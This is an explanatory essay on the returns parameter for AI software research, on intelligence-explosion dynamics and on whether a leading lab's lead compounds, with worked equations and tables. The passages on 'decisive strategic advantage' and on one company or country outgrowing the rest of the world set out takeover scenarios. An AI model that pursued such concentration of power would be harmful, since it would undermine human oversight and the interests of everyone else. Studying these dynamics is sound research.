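# Returns to AI Software Research and Whether a Leading Lab's Advantage Compounds

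## What does the returns parameter measure, and why is one the dividing line?

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the effort that goes into improving it. Economists have worked out similar figures for crops, medicines and computer chips. AI is unusual because AI systems now do a good part of the work of improving AI, so better software leads to more research, which leads to better software. Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on r. The value of r also largely determines whether a company that is ahead will pull further ahead once AI systems do the research.

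The loop already exists in part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were by then shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but people clearly no longer do all of this work.

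### Efficiency, research input and the loop between them

Developers can improve an AI system by using more computing power or by making better use of the power they have. OpenAI took the first route with GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2. The second route is to improve the software, in a broad sense that covers the design of the network, the training method, the choice of data and the code that connects them.

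Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures the second route. If training a model to a given test score took 1,000 chips for a month last year and takes 500 of the same chips for a month now, efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. Matching GPT-2, the paper's example, took 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Efficiency rose more slowly in image recognition, where OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as cited in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI.

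Both figures concern training. The efficiency of running a finished model improves at its own rate and affects the feedback loop more directly, since it determines how many copies of the model a given set of chips can run. Forethought assumes the two kinds of efficiency improve at about the same pace. The simple theory goes further and uses a single A for both.

Research input, R, is the effort that goes into improving AI software, whether people or AI systems supply it. For a human team, it is roughly the headcount. For AI systems, it is the number of copies at work, adjusted for how much each gets done. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If someone then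 finds a way to run each copy on half the computing power, the same chips can immediately run twice as many copies.

That speed is why forecasters treat software separately from hardware. Better chips also help to design better chips, but each round requires factories and construction, which take years. A software improvement can be used immediately in the research that produced it. A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress driven by software improvement alone, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also requires the growth rate to keep rising as the technology improves, which excludes a burst that speeds up progress for a year and then fades.

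A feedback loop alone does not prove that such an explosion will come. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the existence of feedback "supplies no growth law by itself". For example, engineers have used chips to design better chips for decades without runaway growth. The growth law has to come from elsewhere, and nearly everyone who models this question takes it from the same source.

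### The law of motion

In the growth models of the early 1990s, an economy's technology improved at a rate proportional to the number of its researchers. Twice the researchers meant twice the growth rate, for good. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the records of industrialised countries contradict this. The number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Something was absorbing the extra effort, and Jones modified the equation to allow for it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies the modified equation to software:

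growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

The growth rate is the proportional increase in A per unit of time, so 50% a year means the same thing at any level of A. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace but doesn't affect whether growth speeds up or slows down, which depends on the two exponents.

The duplication exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling it multiplies the pace by only 1.41, because some researchers pursue the same idea and others wait for a colleague's result, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

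The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency reduces the rate at which the same team improves the software to 71% of what it was; at β = 1, it halves the rate. Economists call this "fishing out", after a pond where the easy catches go first. Tadepalli gives two examples of discoveries in AI research that brought large gains but can't be made again: removing duplicated text from the web pages used to train language models, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data for a given amount of computing power.

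With a fixed human staff, then, any β above zero means that growth slows, and goes on slowing. Keeping efficiency growing at a steady rate takes an ever larger research effort. How much larger is what r describes:

r = λ / β

To see why this ratio counts doublings, suppose that A and R both grow exponentially at steady rates. The growth rate of A is then constant, so the right-hand side of the law of motion must be constant too. Each doubling of R multiplies that side by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β. These effects cancel only if λ times the number of doublings of R equals β times the number of doublings of A over the same period, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reach the same result with calculus, as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, and they credit the name "returns to research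 effort" to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If a field has r = 2 and its research effort doubles every year, its efficiency quadruples every year.

Forethought defines the parameter slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of *cumulative* research, meaning all the research done so far. Under steady exponential growth, both definitions give the same number, because if a quantity doubles every year, its running total eventually does too.

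The parameter r measures how much efficiency a lab eventually gains from a larger research staff, while the speed at which the gain arrives depends on λ and β separately. When a lab doubles its staff, its pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, then falls back as the extra progress uses up the easier ideas. If the lab keeps the larger staff indefinitely, the law of motion puts its efficiency, in the long run, r doublings above where it would otherwise have been. A lab with r = 2 therefore gains two extra doublings, but only over the long run.

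### When AI systems do all the research

Up to this point R has come from outside the equation, as a hiring decision. Now let AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers that those chips can run is proportional to how efficient the software is, so R = c · A, where c stands for the chips. Putting this into the law of motion gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

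Only the last factor changes over time. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which equals 2^(λ(1−1/r)) because β = λ/r. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if r is above one, which makes the exponent positive, and more time if r is below one, which makes it negative. The table shows the doubling times for λ = 1 when the first doubling takes twelve months.

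| r | β | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | × 1.41 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | × 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | × 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

In the bottom row, the software keeps improving by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total grows.

Forethought illustrates this without exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers,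 two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing by half at each step, the following doubling takes just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when the workforce grows by more than the work needed for the next doubling and slows down when it grows by less. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, r would be one and every doubling would take two months.

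The dividing line is one because, in this setting, research input rises in exact proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of A doubles R, and r is the number of further doublings of A that result. If the stock of chips were also growing, research input would rise faster than efficiency, and progress could accelerate with r somewhat below one, which is why Epoch AI calls the fixed-hardware case conservative. Epoch AI also warns that the equation includes thinking as the only input, so it overstates the case for acceleration if software progress also depends on experiments whose resource needs don't fall much as software improves.

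Fields with the same r can accelerate at very different rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software research. Duplication is heavy at these values, so doubling the researchers raises the pace by only about a third. But r is still above one, at 1.25, because difficulty rises even more slowly. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 6%. A field with the same r but no duplication (λ = 1, β = 0.8) would gain about 15% per doubling. Both accelerate, but an observer could easily mistake the early years of the first for steady growth.

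Notation varies in the literature. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for the absolute rate of change. Ord's r crosses one exactly where λ/β does, but the two usually differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5, while λ/β is 2.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

When r exceeds one, even slightly, the equation predicts that software will double infinitely many times in a finite period. In the top row of the table, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, and twelve months plus 8.5 plus 6 plus 4.2 and so on comes to 41 months. In general, the total time is the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − 2^(−(λ−β)). With a first doubling of twelve months, it is about eighteen and a half years using GATE's exponents and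 a little under eight years for the field without duplication.

No real process can do this. On the top row's schedule, the forty-first doubling takes half a minute and starts from software already a trillion times as efficient as at the beginning. Before then, progress must hit some limit on how efficient software can be or on how fast anyone can train and test a new system. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects the infinity to happen, and suggests reading it as physicists read infinities in their models, as a sign that past some point the model no longer applies and something it leaves out takes over. The model can still be useful before that point. An exponential curve describes the first weeks of an epidemic well, even though it eventually exceeds the number of people alive, and an equation with a vertical asymptote could likewise describe a long stretch of AI progress before it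 fails. The finite date itself is of very little use as a forecast, because what happens near it depends on the part of the model least likely to be true.

In the derivation, AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter, so Ord prefers to call the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. Ord treats it as something like a lower bound, because real AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli sees a bias in the other direction. If only the total amount of research labour counts, then some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli rightly finds this implausible, since a million copies of a mediocre researcher may get stuck where one good researcher would not. Forethought tries to cover both cases by definition,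 counting an improvement in ability as one doubling if it adds as much to the AI systems' total output as doubling their number would. This keeps the equation intact but makes A much harder to measure.

### Full automation is not enough

The idea that machines could improve themselves explosively goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. In a passage that Ord quotes, Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Versions of this argument are still common, and they usually claim that once AI can do all of AI research, runaway progress follows.

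Good's "unquestionably" is unwarranted. Cunningham and colleagues reply that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find quickly enough, or if some scarce input holds back the loop. The derivation above supports the first of these points. Even if AI systems do all of the research without human help, and each generation builds a better one, the growth rate halves at every doubling when r is 0.5. Good's argument establishes that the machines can go on improving their successors, but not how much work each further improvement takes.

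Part of the confusion may come from conflating two effects of automation. The first is an immediate jump in the pace of progress. Replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions raises research input about a thousandfold. In theory, under the law of motion, this makes progress a thousand times faster if λ is 1, or sixteen times faster if λ is 0.4, whatever the value of r. The second effect is how the pace changes afterwards, which depends on r. A lab's progress could therefore speed up sharply when it automates its research and then slow down for years.

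Progress can remain fast for months even as it slows. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is by definition a fizzle, but it still produces about a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so after the first month the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. For the first few weeks, an outside observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

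Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. An explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough and efficiency improves fast enough, but neither can make up for a shortfall in the other. The efficiency condition is the familiar one, a return above one, and Tadepalli's calibration puts the return at almost exactly one.

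## What happens to a lab's lead when the parameter is above, at or below one?

Suppose two labs run this loop and are identical except that one started earlier. If r is above one, the leader's software keeps pulling further ahead of the follower's. If r is exactly one, the leader stays ahead by the same factor, and if r is below one, that factor gradually shrinks toward one. In all three cases the follower stays the same number of months behind. A leader that also has more computing power does better than this and can end up far ahead even when r is below one.

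Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps between AI companies. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The law of motion shows when these warnings hold and how quickly a gap would open. The formulas and numbers for two labs below follow from that law by ordinary calculus, except where a published model is named as the source.

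### Why the follower stays equally far behind in time

As before, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Write m for the exponent λ − β, which is positive when r is above one, zero at one and negative below. Write c for θ times the number of chips to the power λ, and no longer for the chips alone. The absolute rate of improvement is then:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+m)

This equation applies to both labs with the same λ and β, which stay constant as the software improves. The labs also share nothing, which is the least realistic assumption because real followers copy a lot.

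The equation is easiest to solve for A^(−m), which changes at the constant rate −m·c. If A₀ is the efficiency at the start, then

A(t) = (A₀^(−m) − m·c·t)^(−1/m) when m is not zero

A(t) = A₀ · e^(c·t) when m is zero

When two labs have the same c, the difference between their values of A^(−m) stays constant. Dividing that difference by m·c gives the time lag, which is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. A lead that comes only from a head start therefore stays the same length in time, whatever the value of r.

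In the equation, the pace of progress depends only on how good the software already is, not on the date, so the follower repeats the leader's history with a fixed delay. When the follower reaches an efficiency of 10, it is in the same position the leader was in at 10, and it will take just as long to get to 11.

The efficiency ratio behaves differently. It grows at the difference between the two labs' growth rates:

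growth rate of the ratio = c · (A_L^m − A_F^m)

A_L is the leader's efficiency and A_F is the follower's. Since A_L is larger, the bracket has the same sign as m and is zero when m is zero. So the ratio grows when r is above 1, stays constant when r equals 1, and shrinks towards 1 when r is below 1.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold differently, by asking whether a small disturbance to a lab's progress grows or dies away over successive development cycles. It grows if AI's contribution to research outweighs the rate at which research gets harder. A small lead over an otherwise identical lab is such a disturbance, and with the simple equation above, Burtsev's measure reduces to λ/β.

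The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's widens under any rule that makes the growth rate rise with efficiency, even if efficiency never reaches infinity at a finite date. One of Ord's examples is dA/dt = A · log A, under which growth keeps accelerating but A is finite at every date. If the leader starts at 4 and the follower at 2, with time in years, the ratio is 2 at the start, 6.6 after one year and 168 after two. Rejecting the infinity as an artefact, as nearly everyone does, is therefore not a reason to dismiss compounding leads.

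### A worked example

Let the leader start at an efficiency of 2 and the follower at 1, with c = 1 a year and λ = 1.

| r | m | Time lag, in years | Ratio at the start | Ratio after one year | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 2 | 5.8 | 38 after 1.3 years |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 | 2 at any date |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.09 after ten years |

In the top row, the leader is at 23 and the follower at 4 after one year. After 1.3 years they are at 307 and 8, a ratio of about 38. The follower is still only seven months behind, but the leader now improves far more in seven months. The leader's equation reaches infinity after 1.41 years, when the follower is at about 12. Five days earlier the ratio is around 1,800, which is not credible. Even the ratio of 38 requires the leader to make its software about 150 times as efficient as when it started, and whether software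 can improve that much is a separate question.

In the bottom row, efficiency rises by one unit a year in both labs, so the leader stays exactly one unit ahead, but that unit is a shrinking fraction of each lab's efficiency. For values of r between 0.5 and 1 (still with λ = 1), the absolute gap widens while the ratio shrinks. At r = 0.7, the gap grows from one unit to almost eight over ten years, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.16. The ratio is a better guide than the gap to the labs' relative strength, because if both have the same chips, a lab with 1.16 times the efficiency can run only 16% more AI researchers.

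Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to convert efficiency ratios into differences in model capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing AI models across benchmarks. The slope they use implies that each doubling of efficiency, with training compute unchanged, adds about 4.5 points. Ratios of 2, 5.8 and 38 would then correspond to gaps of about 4.5, 11 and 24 points. For comparison, they put Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The conversion treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more training compute, but their paper cites evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale.

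How quickly a lead compounds depends on m as well as on whether r exceeds one. If the leader's efficiency has risen by a factor x since the start, the new ratio ρ and the initial ratio ρ₀ satisfy

ρ^m − 1 = (ρ₀^m − 1) · x^m

Under this formula, if r = 2 and λ = 1, the leader must improve about sixfold before a twofold lead becomes fourfold. The required improvement is 46-fold if r = 1.25 and λ = 1, and about 8,000-fold with the GATE model's default exponents, which also give r = 1.25 but with heavy duplication. The lead still compounds in that last case, but software might well hit a limit before the effect became noticeable.

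### When only the leader has automated

In practice, the leader will automate its research first, while the follower still relies mainly on people. That period can change the ratio more than anything that happens afterwards.

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, illustrates the effect with two racing cyclists. On a flat road, a rider who is thirty seconds ahead stays the same distance ahead. When that rider reaches a downhill stretch and speeds up, the distance between the two grows, even though the lead is still thirty seconds and both are pedalling equally hard.

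The riders stand for rich and poor economies. In the model, machines take over a growing share of economic tasks, and poor countries follow the same path ten years later because they have less money to buy machines and because low wages make replacing workers less worthwhile. A fully automated economy in the model grows at 18% a year, which multiplies income by 5.2 over ten years, so the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. The delay is constant because the model assumes that the cost of machines falls steadily everywhere while poor countries stay at the same relative disadvantage. For two identical labs that share nothing, a constant delay follows from the law of motion.

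A lab's lead can grow sharply for a time even when r is below one. If a follower is six months behind while human researchers double efficiency every nine months, the leader is 1.6 times as efficient as the follower. If the leader then automates, with r = 0.7, λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a month, as in the earlier example of a fizzle, its efficiency rises 14-fold in the six months before the follower reaches the same point and automates too. The leader is then 14 times as efficient as the follower. That ratio falls to 3.3 six months after the follower automates and to 2.2 after a year.

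The lead would grow explosively during the first six months only because one lab had reached the period of fast growth and the other hadn't. An outside observer who measured the ratio then couldn't conclude that r was above one. Coefficient Giving describes the corresponding outcomes for national incomes: the gap closes again if the boost to growth fades, stays at about fivefold if growth settles at a high rate, and grows explosively if growth keeps accelerating.

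A lab's lead in level can grow while its lead in time stays the same, and even careful thinkers have confused the two. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* partly retracts its author's 2019 argument that one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or DSA, meaning enough of an advantage to take over the world. The argument held that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough once progress was very fast, and that a leader hoarding its ideas would probably keep or lengthen such a lead. Hoarding increases the lead in ideas, but not necessarily the lead in time. If every project innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many unshared ideas to be one year ahead. The review compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at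 the top.

In the essay's simplest model, a project's progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. This is the case r = 1, so the absolute difference in ideas between projects grows but the ratio doesn't. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate others shouldn't depend on the lead in ideas. The writer replied "Maybe" and suspected there was a better model along those lines.

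The answer seems to depend on what the leader wants to do with its lead. If it wants to use better software immediately, for example to find security flaws that a rival's systems would miss, its advantage depends on how much better its software is than the rival's. If it needs to build something that takes a long time, such as factories or power plants, its advantage depends on how many months it has before the rival catches up. Acceleration above r = 1 greatly helps a lab that can use the software immediately, but it helps a lab with something to build only to the extent that better software speeds up the building.

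### A leader with more computing power

So far the leader has had only a head start. An input advantage works differently, because it affects the speed of progress permanently.

A lab with k times as many chips has a c that is k^λ times as large but the same m, since m depends only on how ideas accumulate. In effect, the better-equipped lab follows the same path as its rival, k^λ times as fast. Burtsev similarly argues that more compute, money or staff can speed up progress without bringing a lab any closer to the threshold for self-amplification.

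If both labs start level, the follower takes k^λ · t years to reach the efficiency that the leader reaches in t years. The time lag is therefore (k^λ − 1) · t, which grows steadily whatever the value of r. If the leader has twice the chips and λ = 1, the follower is one year behind after one year and three years behind after three. If λ = 0.4 instead, the lag grows by only about four months each year.

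*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two measures of how far behind a follower is. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. With a pure head start and no copying, the two are equal. If the leader has twice the chips and λ = 1, then after four years the calendar lag is two years but the catch-up time is four. Saying that the follower is "two years behind" can therefore make the leader's position look weaker than it is.

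The efficiency ratio depends on r. Consider first what happens when people do the research. A lab with k times as many researchers as its rival ends up k^r times as efficient, because each doubling of research input eventually yields r doublings of efficiency. When AI systems do the research, that extra efficiency also supplies more AI researchers, whose work yields a further r² doublings, and those yield r³, and so on. The doublings add up to r + r² + r³ + …, which equals r/(1−r) when r is below one. The long-run ratio is then k^(r/(1−r)). For a leader with twice its rival's resources, the difference is large:

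| r | Long-run ratio if people do the research | Long-run ratio if AI systems do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 512 |
| 1 | 2 | grows without limit |

A lab with twice the compute gains much more from it at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.5, although the feedback loop weakens over time in both cases. There is therefore no sharp line at r = 1 between safe and runaway leads. At exactly one, both labs' software improves exponentially but at different rates. If the growth rate c is 2 a year for the leader and 1 a year for the follower, the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's doubles about every eight months for as long as the equation holds.

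However, the ratio can take decades to approach its long-run value. Suppose both labs start at an efficiency of 1, with the same values of c as before. At r = 0.7, the ratio eventually reaches 5. It gets to 4 after about ten years, when the leader has improved its software roughly 200-fold. At r = 0.9, the ratio needs about fifty years to get halfway to 512, and by then the leader's software is seven billion times as efficient as at the start. The figure of 512 is therefore useless as a forecast, though it does show that small differences in r matter a great deal when r is near one.

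When the parameter is below one, the long-run ratio between the labs doesn't depend on which started first. An input advantage still matters, so the lab with more chips eventually leads, however late it began.

### Whether a better-equipped follower can overtake

Above r = 1 the order of arrival matters, because the leader's growth rate rises with its efficiency and a follower with more chips may never make up the difference. It overtakes only if

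c_F / c_L > ρ₀^m

where c_F and c_L are the two labs' constants and ρ₀ is the initial efficiency ratio. This is the same as requiring the follower's software to be growing faster, in percentage terms, at the outset. If it is, the ratio falls, which gives the follower a further advantage. If it isn't, the ratio rises and the follower's chance gets worse.

In the example with r = 2, the threshold is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. A follower with c = 1.5 catches up after fourteen months, when both labs have an efficiency of about 68, and then pulls ahead. A follower with c = 1.4 never catches up.

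The chip advantage a follower needs is ρ₀^(1−1/r), whatever the value of λ. If the leader is twice as efficient, the follower needs 41% more chips than the leader at r = 2, but only 15% more at r = 1.25. Even if ideas never became harder to find, it would need at most twice as many. By this measure, a modest efficiency lead gives a lab rather weak protection against a rival with much more hardware.

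The longer the follower waits to add chips, the more it needs. If the follower in the example begins with the same number of chips and acquires more only after a year, it must overcome a ratio of 5.8 and needs 2.4 times the leader's chips. After 1.3 years it needs about six times as many. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, finds a similar pattern in a much broader model from the research organisation RAND. The model follows two competing economies through thousands of combinations of assumptions. In it, early leads fade or compound depending on the strength of the feedback, and a follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap is small.

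Sytsma also finds that leads can compound without an intelligence explosion. A leader may learn from deploying its AI more widely, or spend its profits on more hardware. Either mechanism breaks the assumption of fixed chips. If r were below one, a head start in software would still fade, but a leader that used it to earn revenue and spent that revenue on chips would gain an input advantage, which doesn't fade.

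A calibrated example in Gan shows that inputs can outweigh position. Two countries race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the leader pauses for three years while the follower continues in secret. The follower takes the lead during the pause, but at equal capability its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, and once ahead, it has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts and finishes first, less than four months later. Gan fitted the figures to a scenario in which the leader starts six months ahead, so they are implications of that scenario, not measurements of the two countries' real abilities.

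### Unequal labs and a changing r

Two labs can have different values of r. One may be better at turning AI-generated ideas into finished systems, for example because it tests and approves them faster. If the leader's r is above one and the follower's is below, a fixed stock of extra chips could put the follower ahead only temporarily, because its growth keeps slowing while the leader's keeps speeding up.

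Burtsev simulates three secretive labs with little exchange between them. The strongest starts exactly at the threshold and the other two start below it. Their capabilities gradually diverge as small differences in feedback strength accumulate over successive generations of AI. Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration, so the scenario shows that such divergence is possible but not how large it is likely to be. It suggests that a lab could build a substantial lead without rivals recognising a takeoff at any point.

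A single lab's r may also change as its software improves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary parts whose compute use adds up, where AI can improve only one of them. Progress may be explosive at first, but it stalls once the other part uses nearly all the compute. Another of their examples is code that already runs at half its maximum possible speed, which can become at most twice as fast.

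A fall in r changes the ratio between the leader's software level and the follower's but not the time lag between them, provided that r depends on the level of the software and not on the date. The leader is first to reach the level where progress is harder, so it slows down first, and the ratio shrinks while the follower is still making easier progress.

### Whole economies and a single company

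The best-known version of the compounding argument concerns countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that when two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it will still be eight times the size in a century. AI that could do both mental and physical work might end this, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument, and illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

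Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y is national output, Y₀ is its starting value and k is a constant, unrelated to the multiple of chips above. Every country's output follows the same equation, but larger countries start with a higher Y₀. In theory, the largest eventually produces more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

This is the two-lab solution with m = 1, an extreme case. In software research, it would require λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that researchers never duplicated one another's work and ideas never got harder to find. By the time the American economy reached infinity, a British economy that started at one-eighth its size would have grown by just 14%. A large m is less far-fetched for a national economy than for a software lab with fixed chips, because the economy can build more machines as well as better ones, which creates feedback loops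 the lab lacks. Even so, Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade weakens the simplest form of the argument. If countries trade extensively, the relevant unit is the trading bloc, and a United States with 25% of world output would be outgrown by a bloc containing the other 75%. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson considers this achievable. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would put the United States at about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

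The counterpart among AI labs would be an alliance of followers. At r = 2, a lab with a twofold efficiency lead can stay ahead of a rival with up to 41% more chips. Two followers that each had as many chips as the leader could therefore overtake it by pooling their chips.

Another difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and cutting it would be very costly. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut output to a third on both sides, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and that losing a few weeks of growth might seem minor once economies were doubling every year or faster. The assumption that both sides would suffer equally weakens this reply, because a country that lacked one indispensable machine could suffer far more than the country that made it.

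Davidson also considers whether a bloc would hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and all 51 can foresee this. A shared ideology or a government able to prevent a split might overcome the problem. The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop copying.

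An appendix describes a scenario in which one company comes to own more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It would still lack physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time, more than the rest of the world has.

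A higher efficiency ratio does not lengthen the nine-month time lag, but better software can shorten the machines' doubling time. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years. Davidson therefore judged the scenario plausible but unlikely. A later note raises the estimate somewhat, because the company would be designing its machines with the much more capable AI available at the end of a software intelligence explosion.

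## How is the parameter estimated from past efficiency gains?

Nobody can yet observe r for research done by AI systems alone, so researchers estimate it from past research done by people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the usual reasoning. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the returns are high enough for the loop to accelerate once better algorithms supply that effort. Estimating r this way requires records of efficiency and research input, and a way to compare them.

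The parameter can be estimated quickly by dividing one growth rate by the other, or more carefully by fitting the law of motion to a long series of measurements. Computer chess has good enough data for both methods; division gives 2.4 and fitting gives 0.83. A head start would compound at the first value and fade at the second, so the choice of method can matter as much as the data.

### Dividing one growth rate by the other

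Under steady growth, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by the growth rate of research input, g_R. The law of motion in logarithms also shows what happens when growth isn't steady:

ln g_A = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln R

Each year ln A rises by g_A and ln R rises by g_R, while θ stays the same. So

yearly change in ln g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

Steady growth makes the left side zero, which leaves

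g_A / g_R = λ / β = r

r equals the time research input takes to double divided by the time efficiency takes to double, so we can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately.

Tadepalli applies this to the leading AI companies, with efficiency growing by 0.92 log points a year and staff by 0.86. A log point is a unit of continuous growth in which a doubling always counts as 0.69. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times a year, or once every nine months. Staff doubles 1.24 times a year, or about once every 9.7 months. Dividing gives

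r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.33 / 1.24 = 1.07

Each doubling of staff has gone with an increase in efficiency by a factor of about 2.1, which puts r slightly above one. If staff had grown by 151% a year instead of 136%, r would have been exactly one. Tadepalli's 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, mostly because the efficiency figure is so uncertain. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measurements. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three measurements of training efficiency. The staff figure combines OpenAI's headcount with Epoch AI's data on AI laboratories, both since late 2022.

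The weakness of estimating r as g_A / g_R is that it assumes steady efficiency growth. The ratio overestimates r when growth is slowing, because the left side of the second equation is then negative, and underestimates r when growth is speeding up. Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio still works for a steadily rising research input if λ is large, but it can be far off if λ is small.

### Fitting the law of motion to a series

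Fitting does without the assumption of steady growth. The researcher looks for the values of λ, β and θ that best reproduce the fast and slow periods in an actual record. The law of motion, solved between two dates, supplies the link:

A(end)^β − A(start)^β = β · θ · (R^λ added up over the period)

Each period between two measurements of efficiency gives one equation. There are three unknowns, so the estimate needs at least three periods, which means four measurements. Because progress also varies randomly, it needs more than that.

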